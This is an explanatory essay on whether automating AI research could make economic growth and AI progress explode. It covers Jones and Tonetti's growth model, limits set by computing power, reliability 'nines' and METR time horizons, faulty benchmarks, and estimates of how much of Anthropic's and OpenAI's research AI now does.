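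In the team example, if machines take over a fraction x of the remaining tasks each year and people move to the rest, output per worker grows by about x/(1 − σ). With x = 1.7% and σ = 0.3, that is 2.4% a year, enough to account for all the growth Jones and Tonetti attribute to more effective labour. The steady growth of the past is therefore consistent with machines taking over a roughly constant share of the remaining tasks each year.

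The estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgements. If the true rate of automation was half what those judgements imply, the estimated lead of machines over people falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results.

### Slow and fast futures

Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which in turn speeds up automation. They simulate two futures starting in 2020. In one, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the rate seen in private business. In the other, they improve as fast as machines in the computer industry, which improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do.

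In the version dated March 2026, the first future is almost a continuation of the past. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. In the second, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

Jones and Tonetti also compare two cases for the last tasks. Growth explodes if machines can take over every task, but if 3% of tasks can never be automated, it eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which they assume is 0.5% a year. In the slow future, the two cases look almost the same for 75 years, so an economist in 2080 still couldn't tell much from the growth rate about which one was coming.

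The numbers have changed with each version. Jones and Tonetti's January slides used σ = 0.5, and their main case had a vertical asymptote about 178 years away. The March version uses σ = 0.3, and the corresponding case has no asymptote. Jones's May slides raise growth in the fast future to 13%, which the blog Bayesian Investor dates to 2040. The slow future has changed much less.

A rough formula helps to explain these changes. Jones and Tonetti have a measure of feedback that plays a similar part to the exponent p in the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p:

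p ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ))/3%

Here 0.5% is the yearly improvement in people and 3% is the initial growth of output. In the slow future, x = 1.7% and σ = 0.3, so p is just under 1. With σ raised to 0.5, p rises to 1.3, which is why the January version exploded. In the fast future, x is about 4% and p is about 2.1.

With p that high and growth starting at 4.2% a year, the formula from the growth equation puts the asymptote about 23 years away. In the full simulation it is nearly 40 years away, because weak links slow the approach. The simulation assumes that the whole economy switched to the computer industry's pace in 2020, which did not happen, so it is safer to read the result as about four decades from whenever such a switch occurs.

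Jones thinks weak links delay AI's benefits but could bring some dangers sooner, because damaging a single link can do great harm. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would add little to GDP, yet someone could use it to attack the financial system.

### Whether the last tasks could fall quickly

The main dispute is whether the next few decades will resemble the last seven. Coey (2026) notes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that nothing about Jones and Tonetti's model is particularly "AI", and suggests several ways AI could differ from earlier automation.

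One objection is that inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves all tasks in a fixed pattern, but a task that held back the whole economy would be extremely profitable to automate. This is a fair criticism of the model's long-run pattern. It matters less for the historical estimates, because inventors had the same incentive in the past and the measured rate of automation already includes their response. The objection would change the forecast substantially only if AI made inventors better at automating the particular tasks they choose, or if the incentive became much stronger.

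Coey also wants the model to include digital workers, whose number could grow far faster than the human population. But the model already allows capital to replace people completely at any task, so counting some of that capital as digital workers would change little. The result could change if AI is more general than earlier machines. A tractor can till a field and do almost nothing else, while an AI system that learned like a person might become able to do many of the remaining tasks at about the same time. The long tail of tasks in the historical data would then be a poor guide to future automation.

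Coey also suggests changing how the model represents research. The model treats all ideas alike, so it cannot represent AI research that mainly improves AI. It also keeps the difficulty of finding ideas at its historical level, although AI might help scientists combine earlier work and search more efficiently. Coey admits that proposing these changes is much easier than building them into a model.

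The Bayesian Investor blogger accepts more of the model but disputes its dates, expecting robots that can do general human labour around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Once machines can do all the work that growth requires, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between human and machine tasks stops mattering, because the weak links are no longer human. The blogger still expects other limits, such as energy.

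Jones and Tonetti list tasks they think people will keep for decades, including caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outdo people at any of these tasks that economic growth depends on. The blog mainly extrapolates to physical work from AI's very fast improvement on METR's time horizons and other tests of cognitive work. That is a large step, because METR's horizons are much shorter when a system has to operate a computer by sight, and self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years since the 2005 robot race that Jones treats as their starting point.

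But the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents could do much useful work, so a recent break in the trend would not appear in them.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with the finding by Davidson and colleagues that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks, but the two results are closer than this contrast suggests. In the rough formula above, p exceeds 1 at σ = 0.3 if machines take over more than 1.75% of the remaining tasks each year. Even at σ = 0, when no task can make up for another, 2.5% a year is enough. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the rate has been 3.2% in software and 4.2% in computers.

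A low σ therefore isn't enough to rule out an explosion. Whether one happens depends on how fast the human share of the work shrinks, and whether it keeps shrinking once only care work, building repairs and other jobs that are hard to automate are left. Neither side has good data on this.

### Computing power as a weak link in AI research

Computing power limits AI research, and no amount of automation directly removes that limit. Researchers need it to test their ideas, so a laboratory with a million artificial researchers and no more chips than before might spend most of its time waiting for experiments.

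The formula for infinite output gives the size of the problem. Suppose labour and computing power for experiments each make up half of research costs, AI provides unlimited labour, and the supply of computing power is fixed.

| σ between labour and computing power | Largest possible gain in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold |
| 0.61 | 3-fold |
| 0.83 | about 30-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit |

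*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a range from 0 to 0.83, with a main value of 0.61 taken from GATE, Epoch AI's model of an economy undergoing automation. Similar models use values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on how capital and labour substitute for each other across the economy. It is doubtful whether such figures apply to a laboratory where both the researchers and the experiments run on chips.

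Davidson and Houlden's median estimate was that full automation would initially make software progress eight times as fast. With the equal cost shares assumed here, even unlimited labour could not produce that speedup unless σ were at least 0.75. If labour accounted for less than half the cost, σ would have to be higher.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ directly using data on leading AI companies, but two versions of their analysis gave conflicting results. One put σ above 1, which means computing power and research labour substitute easily for each other, while the other put it close to 0, which means they are needed in nearly fixed proportions. Their study is therefore compatible with both the first and last rows of the table.

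The two versions count experiments differently. The first uses the total computing power available for research. The second compares that total with the amount needed to train a leading model, on the assumption that useful experiments have to be close to that size. If so, the same chips can run fewer useful experiments as leading models grow.

Much depends on whether lessons from small experiments hold for large models. If they usually do, better software lets a laboratory run a growing number of useful tests on the same chips, and clever researchers can make more progress by choosing those tests well. If they usually don't, extra researchers soon lack the chips to test their ideas. This is hard to settle with past data because no company has yet had thousands of times more research labour per chip than its rivals. The elasticity of substitution between labour and chips could also change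 under such extreme conditions.

If σ stays below 1 and the number of chips is fixed, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing, and self-improvement through software alone drops below the feedback threshold. Progress can still continue because companies can buy more chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and higher spending together increase computing power almost fourfold a year. If research could grow only as fast as its computing power, it would keep expanding at roughly its recent pace but would not set off an explosion.

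## Why the last errors are said to be the hardest to remove

People may also keep doing a task themselves because machines get it right often, but not often enough. Engineers count reliability in nines. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each additional nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten.

### The march of nines

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, argues that every nine of reliability (90%, then 99%, then 99.9%) takes the same amount of work. He said this in October 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, why self-driving cars had taken so long. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University was driving itself on roads in 1986, and Karpathy had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014. But a demonstration that works 90% of the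 time has reached only the first nine. Karpathy thought his team had got through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla, with more still to go.

If each additional nine takes equal work, the gains in percentage points shrink quickly. Going from 90% to 99% adds nine points, the next step adds 0.9, and the one after that adds 0.09. The last errors are therefore the hardest to remove per percentage point, even though the last nine takes no more work than the first. The mistake is to underestimate how many nines are needed.

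A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% success gives the same pattern. Near the ceiling, the failure rate shrinks exponentially at rate k, so cutting it tenfold takes ln(10)/k, or about 2.3/k. If the success rate doubled every year while still very low, each further nine (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) would take about 3.3 years, slightly less than the climb from 1% to 10%.

The number of nines a job needs depends on what counts as one attempt. Patel said a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles. That is between five and six nines of reliability per mile, but between four and five per ten-mile trip.

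Each nine of reliability need not take equal work. A fault that spoils one drive in a hundred will turn up about ten times in a thousand test drives, but a fault that spoils one in ten thousand will take about a hundred thousand drives to turn up as often. If developers have to see each fault before they can fix it, every nine requires ten times as much testing as the one before. But a better general-purpose model might remove many rare faults at once.

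Patel raised a version of this second possibility. Much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which today's AI models already have to some extent. Using such a model for a new kind of work might therefore be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't sure how much the models provide without further work, and thought they still had many gaps. He agreed that software is far easier to change and copy than anything physical, but thought some software needs as many nines of reliability as driving, since one careless mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people.

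Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, it need not take the same amount of time. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, objects to Karpathy's estimate that AI agents need another decade, arguing that investment has grown enormously and AI already speeds up AI research. If developers did the work twice as fast, each nine would take half as long. Karpathy's figure for Tesla, which works out at 20 to 30 months per nine, is therefore a poor guide to the pace elsewhere.

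Self-driving cars also show that a system can be useful before it is extremely reliable. Patel said that thousands of cars were driving themselves by the time of the interview. Karpathy replied that the services were still small and uneconomical. He added that people in remote centres help the cars more than passengers might expect, though he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. If a car needs help for 1% of its driving time and can detect when it does, one operator could in principle look after up to a hundred cars. An error that the car doesn't detect is much more serious, because nobody knows to step in.

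### Longer tasks leave more room for failure

The success rate of an AI agent depends heavily on how long the task is. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation: an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes counted in the time a person would need. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance. If h is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

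success rate = 2^(−t/h)

If a task is a long chain of steps and failing any one of them ruins the whole task, doubling its length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

To find the length of task at which the agent reaches a higher success rate, p, we can solve the equation for t:

t = h × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

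This gives task lengths of 0.32h for 80% success, 0.15h for 90%, 0.0145h for 99% and 0.0014h for 99.9%. An agent that succeeds half the time at ten-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks shorter than nine minutes.

The model also links the march of nines to the growth in time horizons. For a task of length t much shorter than the horizon h, the failure rate is about 0.69t/h, so it halves each time h doubles. Adding a nine means cutting the failure rate tenfold, which takes about 3.3 doublings. That is about two years if the horizon doubles every seven months, the pace when Ord was writing, or one year at the more recent reported pace of 3.6 months. Each nine takes the same time as long as the doubling time is constant.

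METR's measurements show a larger gap between the time horizons at 50% and 80% success than a constant failure rate would predict. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success. With a constant failure rate, its horizon at 80% would be 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes.

For the newer Claude Mythos Preview, METR put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, which would imply at least 5 hours 9 minutes at 80%. Blockchain News gives the 80% figure as 3 hours 6 minutes, while Naam reads about four hours from METR's chart. (The tasks changed between these two models, so the rise from 27 minutes is not a like-for-like comparison.)

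Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may come from occasional failures at very easy tasks. These failures make METR's fitted curve slope more gently, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

Errors in the human times probably also lower the 80% horizon. About one in five individual human times was off by more than a factor of three. METR's rough correction would raise 80% horizons by about 20%, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

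### Whether failures get rarer during a task

The gap could also mean that the failure rate isn't constant. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that has one more parameter, κ:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's model. If κ is below 1, the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for people. He suggests that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, whereas AI systems keep making random errors.

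For a given 50% horizon, a lower κ raises the success rate on longer tasks and reduces it on shorter ones. With κ at 0.6, an agent would have about a 6% chance of completing a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 0.1% under a constant failure rate. But it would be highly reliable only on much shorter tasks than under a constant failure rate. The table shows the longest task at which an agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon would reach each success rate.

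| Success rate | Constant failure rate (κ = 1) | Falling failure rate (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | under a second |

If the doubling time is constant and κ is 0.6, each nine still takes as long as the one before, but they all take about two-thirds longer. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a further nine would take 20 months instead of 12.

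In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted Hamilton's result because κ was clearly below 1 for every model. He was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5's estimated κ was similar to that of other AI models, because its large gap between 50% and 80% success had led him to expect a κ close to the human one.

Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's does. When he compared them model by model, each fit better seven times. The curves agree closely between 20% and 80% success, where most of the information lies, but according to Ord, Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, while METR's set has 228.

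It is also unclear whether κ reflects what happens during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a 50% horizon of ten hours, and the other half are hard, with a 50% horizon of one hour. The failure rate is constant within every task. The agent succeeds at about 72% of one-hour tasks, which would imply a success rate of under 4% at ten hours if all tasks were alike. The actual rate is 25%, because the agent still completes half of the easy ones. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the agent became more reliable as each task went on.

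Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proves that if tasks can differ in difficulty in any way, no amount of data on average success rates at different task lengths can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

Running an agent on the same task more than once can help show whether its failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant within each task, the agent should succeed twice in a row at one-hour tasks as often as it succeeds once at two-hour tasks, because the total risk is the same. If two successes at one-hour tasks are as likely as one success at a task shorter than two hours, the failure rate rises during tasks. If the matching task is longer than two hours, the failure rate falls.

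Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. For the leading models in the newer data, succeeding at two one-hour tasks was typically about as likely as succeeding at one 1.4-hour task, which suggests a rising rate. The evidence for a rising rate was strongest for five leading models in the older data. In the newer data, it disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on.

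The interpretation also assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one, and these data cannot test that assumption. If longer tasks are also harder per minute, the same result could appear even if the failure rate stayed constant during each task. Giving agents longer and shorter versions of the same task would be a better test.

Zhao's argument doesn't make the 99% horizons any longer, because they depend on the shape of the overall curve, whether that shape comes from changes during a task or from differences between tasks. But the cause affects what developers would have to do. A second attempt or a check by another system could catch many of the errors if an agent fails at random, but an agent that always fails at certain tasks needs a new skill.

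The second kind of failure seems common. GPT-5, for example, never solved a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon. Zhao reports that across METR's data, all of an AI system's attempts at a task ended the same way in 83% of cases. According to another analysis, that figure would be about 60% if the attempts were independent.

### Why a small late gain can matter most

The arithmetic that makes long tasks difficult also makes late improvements valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task made up of many steps, each with the same chance p of success. If one error ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is p^n, so the number of steps an AI system can complete half the time is

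ln(0.5)/ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | about 6,930 |

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest task a system can complete ten times as long. If each additional nine takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy says, that work multiplies the task length by ten each time. Progress that seems to show diminishing returns on short tests can therefore be exponential when measured by task length.

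The formula assumes, for simplicity, that the success rate is the same at every step and that the system never corrects its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a deliberately easy task. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

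Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. At a constant success rate, that would mean less than 95.5% per turn. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect at the start, well above that rate, so the models were getting worse as they went along.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns given to each model. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was somewhat lower at the hundredth turn than at the first, so a long record reduces accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. A model is more likely to make new mistakes when the record contains its earlier ones, possibly because it is trained to continue text in the way the text began. Larger models could complete more turns but were no less prone to this effect.

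This is direct evidence that a failure rate can rise during a task, which Zhao could only infer. It may not apply to current systems, though, because models that reason at length before answering did not become less accurate after seeing mistakes. They also completed many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four without reasoning first, while R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. If the success rate is constant, those last two figures imply about 99.84% and 99.97% per step, so a difference of 0.13 percentage points corresponds to a nearly fivefold difference in length.

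The second simplification, that systems never correct their mistakes, makes the last nines seem more important than they often are. A programmer who makes an error every hour can still finish a month-long project, because tests reveal most of the errors and the programmer fixes them. If an AI agent can do the same, its success depends on how often it makes errors that go uncaught, and catching nine errors in ten reduces that rate as much as making a tenth as many.

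Some real work is less forgiving than the tests. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes a list from METR's own paper of ways its tasks differ from real work, one of which is that mistakes have serious consequences in very few of the tasks. An agent that can try again after a failed software test may do well on METR's tasks but still be unsafe for work such as changing a bank's live database, where a single error can be irreversible.

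### When the error is in the test

The last errors on a hard test are not always the slowest to go. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems published by Epoch AI, did not slow to a crawl as they approached 100%. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and the news site QbitAI reported that Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

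If the odds of success rose at a steady rate over those 14 months, they rose tenfold about every five months. This is a rough average, because Epoch corrected the problems during that time and cut their number from 50 to 43.

The result is also weak evidence about the later nines, since 97.6% is fewer than two nines. A test this small can't measure much higher reliability. Even a perfect score on 43 problems would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 7% on similar ones, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that a system succeeds 99.9% of the time would take about 3,000 successes with no failures. This is one reason METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

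Broken problems are common in well-known benchmarks. In June 2026, Epoch addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. The auditors examined 138 problems that AI models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set.

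Some of the remaining failures on SWE-bench Verified were therefore probably not the AI's fault. If scores on such a test level off, people could easily conclude that the last problems are the hardest, even though some of them are impossible to pass with a correct answer. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training and could have remembered the answers, which would raise their scores.

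A test with a few faults can show progress from 20% to 80%, but measuring each further nine of accuracy, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires a test with about a tenth as many faults. If 1% of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong, a system that makes one mistake in a thousand and a system that makes one in a million will both score about 99%.

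## How far AI research still depends on people

Even a faulty answer key is more than most research has. Nobody can look up whether a question is worth asking, or whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. Many people therefore expect these judgements to be the last part of AI research that machines take over. The argument has three premises:

1. AI systems improve fastest at work that a computer can check cheaply, such as a program that has to pass a set of tests.
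2. Nobody can check research judgement cheaply. A new direction can take months to succeed or fail, and even then it is unclear how the alternatives would have turned out.
3. AI progress depends on that judgement, and faster engineering can't make up for a lack of it.

If all three are true, AI will take over the engineering first, and the judgements left to people will then be a weak link.

METR's recent results support the first premise, since AI did worse on work that required judgement. The second premise is a matter of degree, because laboratories keep records of past experiments, and an AI system could learn from their results.

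The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* concedes that AI models often fail completely to produce interesting hypotheses and research agendas. It also says that deciding which projects get computing power, which involves a lot of office politics, will be much harder to automate than coding. But it describes a hypothetical laboratory where 800 of the 1,000 technical staff look for small efficiency gains and only 200 look for new approaches. Automating the work of the 800 could matter a great deal even if AI could not replace the 200.

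Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also says that big new ideas arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it.

Judgement can also become more important when engineering takes less effort. Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue, and human review of code has become a bottleneck. When computing power is scarce, someone still has to decide which experiments to run.

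### Why better scores might not bring general ability

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, grants that AI could take over all of AI research and argues that this still would not quickly produce general superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems become good at what they can practise.
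2. For most kinds of work, AI companies have plenty of writing about the work but no record of people doing it.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap, because AI researchers without access to real results couldn't tell whether the simulations were right.
5. General superintelligence therefore depends on using AI throughout the economy, which takes time.

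Programming is the main exception to the second step, because the code people leave behind is the work itself. Training a model on text about other jobs is more like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed adds that some of the missing information doesn't exist yet, such as what customers will choose once they have the choice.

He argues that scores can mislead because the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. OpenAI's auditors found the opposite fault, in which tests rejected correct solutions.

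The third step is too strong. A person starting an unfamiliar job has no examples of doing it either, but learns quickly from related experience. An AI system that learned as well as a person could do the same. Reed replies that isolated AI researchers could not develop such a system, because they would lack a varied set of real problems for comparing learning methods. However, they could compare the methods on unfamiliar games, which is roughly what ARC-AGI-3 does. It is unclear whether a system that quickly learns new games would also quickly learn to run a company.

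AI companies already have many customers, so they are not isolated. This fits Reed's view that progress will come through wide use, but it means that the limit he describes is a matter of how fast companies can learn from that use. A company can learn within minutes whether a customer accepts a piece of code, while a drug trial takes years. Reed admits that part of his case is a guess, and he does not think superintelligence is impossible.

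### Whether automated researchers could remove the last obstacle

The usual reply to such arguments is that any remaining obstacle is itself a problem in AI research, so automated researchers would solve it.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) give some grounds for optimism. They compare AI models with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities, on which GPT-4 scores 27% overall and GPT-5 scores 57%. GPT-5's only zero is for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. They expect that fixing this will take a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, and that ordinary research will close the other gaps. One of those gaps was in visual puzzles, and AI has since passed the human average on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of such puzzles. However, the ten abilities don't include choosing good research questions, so a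 system could score 100% and still be bad at it.

The reply can also be circular. If "automated researchers" means systems that can do everything human researchers do, they already have good judgement, and the reply assumes the obstacle is already gone. If it means systems that can do everything except judge well, they may be unable to tell which attempts to improve their judgement are working. Hall made a similar complaint about stories in which an AI becomes superintelligent overnight.

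People can avoid this circle by continuing to supply the judgement while AI does the rest of the work. A researcher with good ideas about how to train judgement could then test many more of them. This assumes only that slow experiments hold the research back more than a shortage of ideas does. It is a reasonable hope, but it gives no indication of how long the work would take.

Anthropic suggests that research taste might be one more ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. But people can tell at once whether an explanation of a joke is right, and they can rarely judge a research direction that quickly.

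### How much of the work AI does

According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure comes from Anthropic's records of which lines Claude wrote, and the company considers it conservative, partly because those records have gaps. It is weak evidence about who decided what the code should do.

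In September Anthropic published a more direct measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the scale, which Epoch AI developed and which has six levels, including these four:

| Level | How people and AI divide the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | AI plays no part |
| AL3 | AI does large portions of a task under close human direction |
| AL4 ("leads") | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
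| AL5 | AI finds the problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement |

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Claude also measured its own contribution. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* (Vlădescu, 2026) reports that one Claude agent searched internal messages and documents and found about 15,000 activities, a second investigated how staff had carried them out, and a third rated the AI's contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A decision made in conversation may also leave no record for an agent to find, so the index could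 miss some of the judgement that people supply.

The 26% is also a share of activities, and deciding what to train next could matter more than hundreds of smaller ones. The condition for self-sustaining feedback weights tasks by how much they contribute, so the 26% can't be used as AI's share of the work there. And since a person still supplies the prompt at AL4, Claude could lead every activity while people continued to choose all the questions.

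OpenAI made a comparable claim in September 2026, when it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Latent Space, an AI engineering newsletter, reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki described GPT-6 Astra as the intern he had wanted.

OpenAI relied on its own measurements, and under its definition people still set research priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. A "success" in these figures can therefore include a task that would have failed without a person's help.

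### Research with a score and research without one

AI does best when someone else has defined success. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on the share of a performance gap they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which is the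 kind of failure Reed would expect.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that has no ready-made score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

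The contrast between these projects fits the argument that judgement comes last, but there are only two cases. Even if the judges accepted agents' work half the time, they would reject two projects in a row a quarter of the time. The judges had also worked on the same questions, which made them well qualified but may have made them favour their own approach.

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement more directly. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion as better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

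These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. On these figures, the AI's suggestion would beat the person's more than half the time only if fewer than about a third of all human moves were strong. The rise from 51% to 64% is still some evidence that AI can acquire research taste, but it doesn't establish that AI already has better taste than the researchers.

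### Whether the feedback is strong enough

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) build a series of models to find out when AI's help with AI research would keep progress speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed.

In their basic feedback loop, this requires a 1% improvement in algorithms to make AI capable enough to find a further improvement of more than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate each step, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index:

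- A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.
- An unknown percentage of extra research effort comes from each additional point.
- Each 1% of extra research effort eventually raises efficiency by about 1%, so r is about 1. This is because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

The loop therefore sustains itself only if each 0.065 points adds at least 1% to research effort, or about 15% per point.

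Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure using a survey of 130 Anthropic research staff. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model that had no clear benefit for engineers. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives about 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

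This conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting all kinds of algorithmic progress. That would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain would be about 19% per point, above even the original threshold.

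But the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The gain also applies only to people's output, while research needs computing power for experiments too. If human work accounts for half of research effort, a fourfold gain in it would only double the total, or add about 4% per point.

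Some of the paper's other models describe what a hard last stage might do. One separates narrow ability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad ability, which is useful in the wider economy. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes further progress in algorithms 15% faster but reduces how much broad ability gains from a given improvement by 20%, broad ability grows about 8% more slowly after each doubling. Algorithms then improve faster and faster while growth in broad ability slows, which is essentially Reed's scenario.

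In another model, progress requires two processes, and AI can help improve only one of them. Progress speeds up for a while, then stalls unless AI starts to help with the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making AI models run more efficiently, and less with designing new kinds of AI model.

Such limits are possible but far from certain. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write in a METR research note that the evidence for any one limit is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

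### Whether progress has already sped up

METR has since measured the pace of progress inside Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it had access to staff, training details and results from unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports the main result, that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's overall range is 1.3 to 3.

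Anthropic had previously found no sustained doubling of its pace. That is compatible with METR's finding, because METR's range includes values below two and one year's fast pace may not last.

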